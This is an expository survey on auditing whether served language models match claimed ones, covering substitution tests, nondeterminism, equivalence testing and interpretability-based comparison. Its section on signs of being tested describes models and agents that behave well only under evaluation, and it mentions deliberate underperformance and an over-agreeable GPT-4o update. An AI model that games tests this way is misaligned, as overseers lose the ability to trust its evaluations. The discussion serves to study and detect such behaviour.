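When Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on commercial services, the MMD test rejected one Mistral endpoint every time, while the rank test rejected it in 19% of trials. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. Most readers would never notice a missing space, but it could affect a program that joins the reply to other text. Whether the MMD test was wrong to reject the endpoint depends on which contexts the claim of sameness covers.

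### Watching one service for changes

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test only whether a service has changed since the last check. They look for border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability.

Such a prompt is extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights at low temperature. Temperature divides a model's token scores before they become probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates small leads. Suppose two tokens are tied, and a small change to the weights puts one ahead by 0.02. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5%, which would take tens of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%. If one token had been ahead by 1 from the start, the model would choose it practically every time at this lower temperature,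 both before and after the change.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that give different answers. Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and small variations between runs make near-ties behave like ties. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

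Accuracy here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. With five border inputs and three samples of each, the border-input method reached an accuracy of 0.9, and an hourly check at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $2.20 a year. The next-best black-box method, a version of Gao and colleagues' test, reached 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The border-input method reached 0.87 even for models changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

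Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In the clearest case, the provider's public change log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. For most of the others, an outsider can't tell whether the weights, the software or the hardware changed. A method this sensitive is useful for deciding when to investigate further, but most of the changes it can detect may not matter to a user.

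### Why identical weights can give different outputs

On a busy server, rounding can make the same model give different replies to the same prompt. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a Qwen model received one prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though it always output the most likely token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, other people's requests can affect which parts process a token. The type of graphics processor and the version of the software also affect the output.

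These variations have definite causes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that identical inputs gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different cards of the same type, when the processor type, software, quantization format and division of work between processors were all fixed. The remaining randomness came from operations in which parallel threads add to one number in whatever order they finish, which modern inference software rarely uses.

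But providers don't all use the same setup, and the effects can be much larger than a changed last digit. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolates the choice of inference engine, the program that runs the model, as a source of variation in test scores. *Grounded Inference* (2026) cites that paper's largest effect as a swing of 16.6 percentage points on a benchmark, with the same model on the same hardware. Part of this comes from different default settings for choosing tokens, so rounding isn't the only cause.

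*DiFR* proposes a test that allows for rounding. Many engines choose a token by adding random noise, generated from a number called the seed, to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider reveals the seed, a verifier with the same weights can add the same noise and see which token wins. The verifier checks each token using the provider's preceding text, so one mismatch does not affect later comparisons. More than 98% of tokens match when both sides run the model properly. When rounding causes a mismatch, the provider's token usually loses by a small margin; large margins are more common when the model is different. About 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly.

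Few providers reveal their sampling seeds. At temperature 0 sampling is not random, so anyone with the weights can run the test without a seed, but a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model at temperature 0 and a different one at other temperatures.

The verifier must also decide how much variation to accept. For one Qwen model, switching between two popular inference engines changed the outputs about as much as storing the model's record of the earlier text with 8 bits per number. For this reason, *DiFR* leaves one of the engines out of its main set of honest configurations. It concludes that the user must decide which differences count as noise.

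### "The same model" as a set of distributions

Honest providers also choose different temperatures, cut off unlikely tokens at different points, penalize repetition and add their own system prompts. Each choice gives a different distribution of replies from the same weights. The null hypothesis then has to be composite, which means that it allows a whole set of distributions instead of one. If C is the set of acceptable configurations and P_c is the claimed model's distribution under configuration c, the null hypothesis is

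Q = P_c for some c in C.

The test may reject an endpoint only if no configuration in the accepted set C explains its replies. Gao and colleagues did this with two configurations, 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

A larger set protects more honest providers but also lets more substitutions pass. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.60 at temperature 1. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds, from 1.5 to 2.25, which raises the probability to about 0.69. An auditor who accepts any temperature from 0.5 to 1 has to accept any rate of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.69, so a different model that answers "yes" 65% of the time will pass. Asking more questions helps, because a single temperature has to explain the answers to all of them.

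System prompts cause similar trouble because, according to *AgentProv* (2026), tests that compare text wrongly flag honest providers whose system prompts differ. The paper proposes giving the model a task and a set of tools and comparing how often it picks each tool. This test detected when one model was substituted for the other in all 630 pairs tried, but it would miss a change that affected only the model's prose.

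Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published the most thorough test of a composite null in October 2026. They consider a provider that sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. Their method relies on the fact that an honest change of settings shifts all the replies together, while partial substitution adds a few odd replies to a normal batch. It has three steps:

- The auditor runs the claimed model on each reply and measures how surprising its tokens are. Subtracting the surprise expected at a given temperature and dividing by its standard deviation gives a score z.
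- The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes most of the shift that comes from the provider's settings.
- The auditor counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the service if there are too many. The limit is high enough that each of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations would exceed it at most 5% of the time.

For 200 replies, the limits were between 5 and 8. If a provider uses another model for 10% of replies, that is about 20 of the 200, and the test succeeds only if several of those look very odd.

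Mei and colleagues measured false-alarm rates on 26 real endpoints they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. The highest rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. They judged honesty from the providers' descriptions and a short test of whether each endpoint applied the temperature setting, so if one of the 26 was serving a well-hidden substitute, passing it would have counted as correct.

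To measure power, they mixed replies from other models into replies from the claimed one. When 10% of the replies were substituted and the test used 200 requests, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The table gives the results for each model's closest relatives. Short replies have at most 30 tokens, while long ones have up to 400 and use the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model and replies | Substitute | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
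|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, long | smaller-running sibling | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, short | smaller-running sibling | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, long | previous release, from another provider | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, short | previous release, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, short | previous release, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, long | previous release, from the developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 |

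The test failed in the last setting, where its power stayed at or below 0.07 even when a quarter of 400 replies came from the older model. It detected the same model 69% of the time when another provider served it, so detection can depend on the settings under which a substitute runs.

Mei and colleagues adapted the rank test and the MMD test to the same set of acceptable configurations. On short replies, neither adapted test had any power against 10% substitution, because the thresholds needed to avoid accusing any honest provider were too high to detect the substitutions. The tests' earlier results assumed one known configuration, so they are weak evidence of how the tests would perform when the provider's settings are unknown.

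The choice of set also affects who counts as honest. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition and similar penalties from the set, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 27% on short replies. A provider that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones, while endpoints that used 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit on short replies. An auditor who considers 4-bit weights a breach of contract and a system prompt harmless would want the opposite results.

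### Repeating an evaluation

These variations also affect anyone who tries to repeat a published test of a model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of a research group that measures how often a hosted model refuses harmful requests. If a second group later gets a different rate, the first result may have been wrong, the two methods may differ, or the provider may have changed the system without changing its name. The second group can't tell which explanation is right without a stable reference to the system.

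In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable, and reversed the update within four days. The model's name didn't change either time. Anyone who measured its agreeableness that week was measuring a version that was soon withdrawn.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if later users can reliably recover the configuration it is about. They checked whether OpenAI's metadata could bind claims to a system. Some OpenAI responses include a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced the response. The same request, sent repeatedly to six model names over two months in 2026, returned between 37 and 223 different codes per name. No code accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses, even when the name included a date that supposedly marks a fixed version.

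A new code may reflect only a different machine or software version, with no change in behaviour. The study therefore shows that the codes are useless as identifiers, but not that the models' behaviour changed hundreds of times.

A research group can make its results easier to check by publishing its settings and a few hundred raw replies to fixed prompts. Before repeating the evaluation, others can send the same prompts and compare the replies with a two-sample test. If the test finds a difference, the two groups probably didn't measure the same system. If it doesn't, a change of system becomes a less likely explanation for any difference in their results, by an amount that depends on the test's power. This works only if the provider isn't trying to cheat, because a provider that knows the prompts can make a new system answer them like the old one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some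 prompts secret, or having the provider run the model on secure hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the configuration.

### What a pass means

Failing to reject the hypothesis that the served model is the claimed one does not show that they are the same. A provider can pass because it serves the claimed model, because the auditor sent too few requests, or because the test can't detect how the two models differ.

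*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this to claims that compression is "near-lossless". To support such a claim, a test has to show that the difference between the original and compressed models is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 2 percentage points, one test is used to rule out that the original is better by 2 points or more, and the other to rule out that it is worse by 2 points or more. The models count as equivalent only if both possibilities are ruled out. At the 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely between −2 and 2.

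Suppose an original model and its compressed version answer the same 1,000 questions. On 30 questions only the original is right, and on 20 only the compressed version is. The original leads by 1 point. A fair coin would split 50 tosses at least this unevenly about 20% of the time, so the difference isn't significant. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, the results change:

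| Questions | Lead | 90% interval | Significant difference | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point | −0.2 to 2.2 | no | no |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.6 to 1.4 | yes | yes |

The smaller test is inconclusive, while the larger one shows that the models differ, but by less than 2 points. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a similar real case, though it compares each model's scores on English and Korean puzzles instead of comparing two models. Four of the 12 models had significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all 12 met its margin of 10 points. That margin would be too wide for someone buying a "near-lossless" model.

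An auditor can also let the reader choose the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin its data support. In the example above, that would be 2.2 points for the smaller test and 1.4 for the larger.

When a claim covers a whole distribution instead of one score, establishing closeness takes many more samples than looking for a difference. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of samples needed for N possible outcomes. If the test only has to accept the exact reference distribution and reject distant ones, about √N samples are enough. If it must accept everything within half of the rejection distance, it needs about N/log N. For a single next token from Llama 3's vocabulary, these come to roughly 360 and 11,000, before constant factors. For whole replies, both numbers are too large to be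 practical, so auditors have to use a smaller test class.

### Making cheating the null hypothesis

Another way to make a pass informative is to assume, as the null hypothesis, that the provider cheats. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, do this for reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model think longer before answering and usually costs more. They audit relays, which are companies that forward requests to the model's developer and could lower the setting before forwarding them.

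The auditor sends each problem twice in random order, once with the paid setting and once with a lower one. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be better. Ignoring ties, the paid answer would then have only a 1/128 chance of winning seven times in a row. After a long enough run of wins, the auditor therefore rejects cheating and certifies the service. The auditor has at most a 5% chance of certifying a relay that treats both requests alike, even when checking the results after every pair and stopping as soon as they are convincing.

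Six of the seven commercial relays audited failed to get a certificate for at least one model. A failure alone doesn't prove cheating, because extra effort makes too little difference to some models' answers. Only 20 of the 27 models tried could be certified at all. A certificate shows only that the relay treats more expensive requests better than cheaper ones, so a relay that lowers "maximum" effort to "medium" could still get one if the auditor compares "maximum" requests with "low" ones.

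### No disagreement in 10,000 trials

An auditor often runs two models on many random inputs and finds no disagreement. If the models disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of finding no disagreement in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) for small p. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n.

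For 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.03%, which allows up to 300,000 disagreements in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the auditor would need three billion trials without a disagreement.

For the bound to hold, disagreement must be defined so that a model agrees with itself. Two runs of one language model often produce different wording, so the auditor has to compare something more stable, such as whether each model approves or refuses a request. The trials must also be independent. If the auditor sends each of 100 prompts 100 times, and disagreement depends mainly on the prompt, the test provides closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000, and the bound is about 3%.

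Finally, the tester must draw the trials at random from the requests people will actually make. Even then, all 300,000 disagreements could involve the same rare subject, such as one drug.

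## Models that agree on one set of tests and differ on another

A bound such as 3/n holds only for the kind of trial the auditor ran. Two models that pass those trials may still differ when a tester tries longer sequences, repeats each question or changes the models' settings. Researchers have found many such cases by adding tests to comparisons that had shown no difference.

### Merging and separating histories

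Suppose a car park has three spaces and a barrier that records each car as "in" or "out". When the car park is empty, the next event can only be "in", and when it is full, only "out". With one or two cars inside, either event can come next, so testing which single event is possible can't distinguish these two states. Testing sequences of two events can, because "in, in" is possible with one car inside but not with two.

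The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalizes this to all finite automata. Two histories lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. The car park starts empty, so "in" and "in, in, out" both leave one car inside. Someone who understands the car park should therefore treat these two histories alike, but should treat "in" and "in, in" differently.

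A predictor can fail at both and still predict next events well. Suppose a predictor for a car park with 1,000 spaces ignores the history and always allows a car to enter or leave. It is wrong only when the car park is empty or full, which is 2 of its 1,001 states. Two models with equal next-token probabilities after every text agree on everything, but a model that is nearly always right about the next token may have learned very little about the underlying states.

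In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the theorem into tests for sequence models. Their merging test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their separating test takes two histories that lead to different states, finds the shortest continuations that are possible after the first but not the second, and measures how many of these the model also allows only after the first. A model allows a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above 1%.

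Three transformers learned from turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and the third from random drives.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Merging test | Separating test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 5% | 24% |
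| Random drives | 100% | 50% | 100% |

On the usual next-turn test, the three models have the same score after rounding. The first model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The models differ when a driver has to leave the planned route. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the first model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced half the turns, the share fell to zero, but the model trained on random drives still produced valid routes for 97% of trips.

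Training on shortest routes partly explains the low separating scores, because it teaches a model to give legal but roundabout routes a low probability. It doesn't explain the merging scores, because the shortest way from a corner to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the corner. However, the 1% threshold makes the merging test strict, since a model fails if it gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other. The model trained on random drives failed this test half the time and still handled detours well, so a failure to merge doesn't always cause visible harm.

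The same tests distinguished two networks that play the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. The two performed similarly on the usual tests, but the championship network failed to merge most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, while the other did well on both new tests. When the experimenters replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal moves, the championship network failed immediately and the other kept playing almost perfectly.

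Language models from the same period show a similar gap on puzzles about who sits where. Llama-3 70B and Qwen 1.5 110B both solved 98% of the puzzles, but Llama passed the merging test 25% of the time and Qwen 53%.

### Same accuracy, different answers

Developers have often compared a compressed model's accuracy with the original's to support the claim that the two match. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, also counted "flips", answers that go from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six kinds of quantization and seven sets of questions, accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

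Gains roughly cancel losses, even though a random change can spoil a right answer more easily than it can fix a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain that an answer usually changes when the model's first and second choices were close, and that the original model is more often wrong on such questions. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the originally right answers on the multiple-choice exam MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

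Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At these rates, 30 right answers become wrong. About 53 wrong answers change, and if one in three of those becomes right, the model gains 18 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 83 answers have changed. In practice, somewhat more than one in three of the changed wrong answers become right, which brings the gains closer to the losses.

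A recent measurement shows how misleading accuracy can be as a measure of closeness. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared four compressed builds of Clef, a model with 27 billion parameters that picks one option from a fixed list, with the original on 31,275 questions:

| Build | Changed decisions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Accuracy, points |
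|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −0.07 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −0.11 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −0.02 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −0.65 |

The Q4_K_M build is the closest to the original in accuracy, but it changed nearly four times as many decisions as the Q8_0 build. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B used as a judge, where 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of the model's decisions but raised its accuracy by only 0.07 points.

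Most of these changes happen on questions where the original's confidence was low. The original Clef gave its chosen option a probability of at least 90% on 19,233 questions. The Q4_K_M build changed 4 of those decisions, the NVFP4 build 28 and the 8-bit builds none. On this set of questions, the 8-bit builds therefore satisfy the confidence-based version of top-1 equivalence for δ = 0.9, and the 4-bit builds narrowly miss it.

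Some decisions change even when the weights stay the same. Running the uncompressed Clef on different software changed about 155 decisions, more than half as many as the 264 that changed in the Q8_0 build. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.3% of scores flipped when the same Llama 3.1 8B model was run twice with the same command. With other hardware or software, up to 2.8% flipped.

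They conclude that a high flip rate alone is not evidence that a model has got worse. An 8-bit build of this Llama model flipped 8.7% of its scores with no loss of accuracy. Instead, they compare losses with gains, using a one-sided version of the coin-toss test from the previous section. For Clef, the Q4_K_M build's 436 losses and 430 gains are no evidence of a decline, but the NVFP4 build's 762 losses and 560 gains are strong evidence of one.

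This test is suited to finding out whether compression has made a model less accurate, but not whether users will get the same decisions. A bank that has already told customers how the original model classified their requests would care about all 1,000 changes. Flip counts also help developers choose between compression methods. In *HiFA4* (2026), an improved method for 4-bit attention (the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens) cut the share of changed predictions for Qwen3-8B on MMLU from 16.3% to 8.2%. The accuracy loss across four benchmarks was small in both cases, at 1.12 and 0.70 points.

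Counting flips still compares only the chosen answers. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the whole next-token distribution of Teuken, a 7-billion-parameter model, with that of its 4-bit version. On questions about everyday physics, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.8% of answers flipped. But the total variation distance between the distributions, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other, averaged 0.56. This distance is also the largest advantage any distinguisher can have on a single token.

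Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can reduce the distance between two versions of a model but never increase it, so comparing answers may miss most of the change. Some of the missed change may be harmless. If one version tends to begin its answer with "The" and the other with "A", the distance is large but the answer may be the same.

### Right once and right every time

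A model can also give different answers to the same question on different tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families, each with four versions of one task. The experimenters ran every version six times and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers in a family right if it tried each version four times.

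The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of families.

Much of this fall is simple arithmetic, but its size depends on how a model's errors are spread. Take three imaginary models, each right 97% of the time on a single try:

- The first has an independent 3% chance of error on every answer. It gets all 16 right in about 61% of families.
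- The second always fails the same 16 of the 544 prompts, each in a different family. It passes 88% of families.
- The third also always fails 16 prompts, but they make up four whole families. It passes 97%.

The single-try score can't distinguish these models. The real models made both kinds of error. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes.

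Requiring at least one right answer out of 16 resembles De Nicola and Hennessy's "may" tests, and requiring all 16 resembles their "must" tests. By the first standard, 14 of the 18 models scored 100%, but by the second, those 14 ranged from 45% to 92%.

Small changes to a question can matter as much as repeating it. One spatial reasoning question had four versions, and 15 of the 18 models failed the same version at least once. That version drew 78 wrong answers, while the other three drew 11 in total. A tester who used only one of those three would have concluded that nearly all the models could do the task.

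Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed it, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. Individual human raters made mistakes too, solving 91% of the original questions from which the experimenters wrote the variants.

### Abilities that a test does not bring out

All the models in that experiment can reason before they answer, and a setting controls how much. Changing this setting doesn't change the weights, but it can greatly change the results. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8% of families at minimum reasoning effort and in 45% at high effort.

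The effort setting can reverse a comparison between two versions. At the highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92% of families and the older GPT-6 Astra passed 83%. At low effort, the newer model passed about 73% and the older one about 81%. Each score has a margin of error of several points, but a tester who used only low effort would have had no reason to suspect that the newer model could be more reliable.

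Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do. Testers can change the model's prompt, let it reason for longer or give it tools, all without changing its weights. They can also fine-tune it lightly, which changes the weights and can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out.

For example, suppose two networks answer "yes" when their output is above 0 and "no" otherwise. The first outputs A(x) − 2, where A is the network from the first section whose output rises from 0 to 1. The second always outputs −2. Both answer "no" to every input, so no input can distinguish them by their answers. Raising the final bias of each network by 1.5 changes the first network's output to A(x) − 0.5, so it answers "yes" whenever x is above 0.5. The second still always answers "no". The first network already distinguished large inputs from small ones internally, and changing one number made this visible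 in its answers.

Real fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it can teach a model new abilities as well as uncover ones it already has. A tester can partly separate the two effects by fine-tuning the old version on the same examples. If the new version becomes good at a task after a few hundred examples and the old one does not, the new version either already had most of the ability or learns the task faster, and prompting alone would not have shown either difference.

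Anyone who claims that a new version has no new abilities should name the methods used to look for them, and testers should apply those methods to both versions with equal effort. Testing with prompts alone may be enough if users can only prompt the model, but it isn't enough if the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. Even with suitable methods, a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because one successful attempt proves that an ability exists, while a failed attempt may only mean that nobody has yet found the right prompt or training data.

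### When behaviour depends on signs of being tested

A model might also behave differently because something in its input suggests a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses this case with a theorem. A policy gives the probability of each action, given the conversation so far and any signs of being tested. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of conversations.
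- Policies may depend on signs of being tested.
- Two different policies agree in every conversation that the tester can observe, but differ in some others.

No test that uses only those conversations can then tell the two policies apart. Each observable conversation has the same probability under both policies, so any score the tester calculates from the conversations has the same distribution, and every distinguisher has an advantage of 0. Passing therefore shows only that a model belongs to the equivalence class of policies that would produce the same test results. That class may include policies that behave well everywhere and policies that behave well only in tests.

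The proof depends mostly on the third assumption and doesn't require policies to react to testing. Networks A and C satisfy that assumption for tests at whole numbers, even though their outputs depend only on x. The assumption fails for Chow's W-method, which uses a finite list of tests. There, the tester assumes a limit on the number of states, and no faulty machine within that limit passes every test. Nobody knows a usable limit of this kind for language models, so the third assumption is reasonable for them. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not as proof that testing can never work.

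If a model can detect signs that it is being tested, further tests of the same kind can be useless. In one simulation, an agent must cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge during testing, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, they failed 0.024% and 48% of the time. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently when its instructions announced an evaluation. This shows that such models can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

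The natural reply is to make tests more varied and more realistic. In the simulation, just ten runs under real conditions would expose the second agent with a probability of 99.9%. A further result in the same paper supports this reply. Let V be the total variation distance between a model's actions in tests and in real use, and let I be the amount of information that the signs carry about which of the two it is in. Then

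V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the only thing that distinguishes them is a cue that is right 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005 (in natural units) and V is at most 0.10, which means the probability of any action can differ by at most ten percentage points between tests and real use. If nothing distinguishes them, I is zero and the actions have the same distribution in both. The model is the distinguisher here, and more realistic tests reduce its advantage in telling tests from real use.

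The reply has limits. The formula concerns average behaviour, so a kind of request that makes up one in a million real uses and never appears in tests barely affects I, even if the model does something terrible in response. Long tasks also give a model more chances to notice small signs of whether it is being tested, and many weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Varied and realistic tests can rule out many policies, but more than one will usually remain.

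### The EU's criterion for a "similarly safe or safer" model

Some claims of sameness have legal consequences. AI companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), relaxes some of these duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. For instance, the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report on that model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company also doesn't need independent outside evaluators to assess a model it has proven comparably safe.

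The chapter's glossary treats such a model as one kind of "similar model", meaning a model that the company assumes, based on public or private information, to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances include the tools and access that allow it to act. The comparison is between individual versions, so a fine-tuned version can have a different status from the model it came from. Because the criterion also allows "safer", it can hold in one direction but not the other, so it doesn't define an equivalence relation.

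How many of the differences in this section a company would notice depends on its evidence:

| Difference | Would the company notice it? |
|---|---|
| Changed answers, same accuracy | not from overall scores |
| Unreliable answers | only if it repeats and varies its tests |
| Abilities that need more reasoning or fine-tuning | only if it tries to bring them out in both models |
| Different behaviour in tests and in real use | sometimes, if its tests are realistic |
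| Failure to merge or separate histories | not unless it causes errors in the tests |

Missing the changed answers may be acceptable, since the chapter is about large-scale risks and most changed answers are near-ties. But if the changed answers were refusals of dangerous requests, the model's propensities would have changed, and missing that would not be acceptable. Testers can check for this by counting refusals separately.

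The chapter's standards for model evaluations, which help with the next three rows, suggest running evaluations many times under different conditions. The glossary defines elicitation as trying to measure the full range of what a model can likely achieve, which a single run at low reasoning effort would not do. It also counts detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming as "deception", and suggests that evaluators document how their tests differ from real use. A company that checked its evidence of similarity against these standards would catch many more differences than one that only compared benchmark scores.

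Size alone is weak evidence of similarity. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker calls the clause broad and gives the example of a developer who trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at the same time, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. This approach works best if the smaller model is weaker in every way that matters. On Humanity's First Exam, however, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 68% of families, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 63%. The difference was largely due to Opus refusing some of the harmless tasks.

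## Tests that reach inside the network

Two networks can agree on every output a tester has checked and still work differently inside. For example, suppose two small networks add three digits, x, y and z. The left network adds x and y first, the right network adds y and z first, and both cap this first sum at 18:

- Left: min(x + y, 18) + z
- Right: x + min(y + z, 18)

Two digits never add up to more than 18, so both networks are correct on all 1,000 inputs made of three digits. But given 10, 10 and 0, the left network returns 18 and the right one returns 20. A tester who has tried only digits but knows which sum each network computes first would have a reason to try larger numbers too.

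Comparing weights isn't enough to tell whether two networks use the same method, because reordering or rescaling neurons changes the weights but not the method. The tester needs a comparison that ignores these changes but still detects a different method.

### Swapping an internal value

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues use interchange interventions to test claims about a network's method. The tester runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces an internal value with the one that the network computes for another input, the source. The tester then makes the same replacement in a simple algorithm and checks whether the two outputs match.

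The example is also a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it computes S = x + y and then adds z. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the normal output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If the algorithm runs on the base input but uses 9 for S, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. If the network stores S at some site, copying that site's value from the source run into the base run should make the network return 12 as well.

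Both networks pass this test at the site of their first sum. The right network's first sum is 5 + 6 = 11 for the source, so after the swap it returns 1 + 11 = 12. The source (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two networks. The left network still returns 12, as the algorithm predicts, but the right network returns 1 + 14 = 15. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence. With 1,000 inputs, there are a million pairs of base and source to try.

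An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables always have the same effect as the matching interventions on the network. Matching the interventions requires an alignment, which specifies where the network stores each variable and how to translate between activations and the variable's values. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm does after the corresponding swap.

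A simpler method is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict a variable from the activations. But a probe can find information the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues' swaps are meant to detect only information that affects the output.

Ordinary output tests are a special case. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes them as comparing a network with an algorithm that has only an input and an output. Adding internal variables to the algorithm gives a larger class of tests. Like bisimulation, these tests take account of intermediate states, but the tester also changes those states.

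### What the tester has to choose

The result depends on which internal sites the tester examines, which interventions they make there, and how they translate activations into the algorithm's variables.

Sites are a problem because different parts of a network can do the same job. Researchers often describe a network's method as a circuit, a small set of components that produces a particular behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. Finding different circuits in two models therefore doesn't prove that the models use different methods.

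The translation can also decide the result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that answers "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose a tester assumes that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. The tester takes the base (0, 1) and copies h₁ from the source (1, 1). The algorithm now has two 1s, so it predicts "yes". But h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "no".

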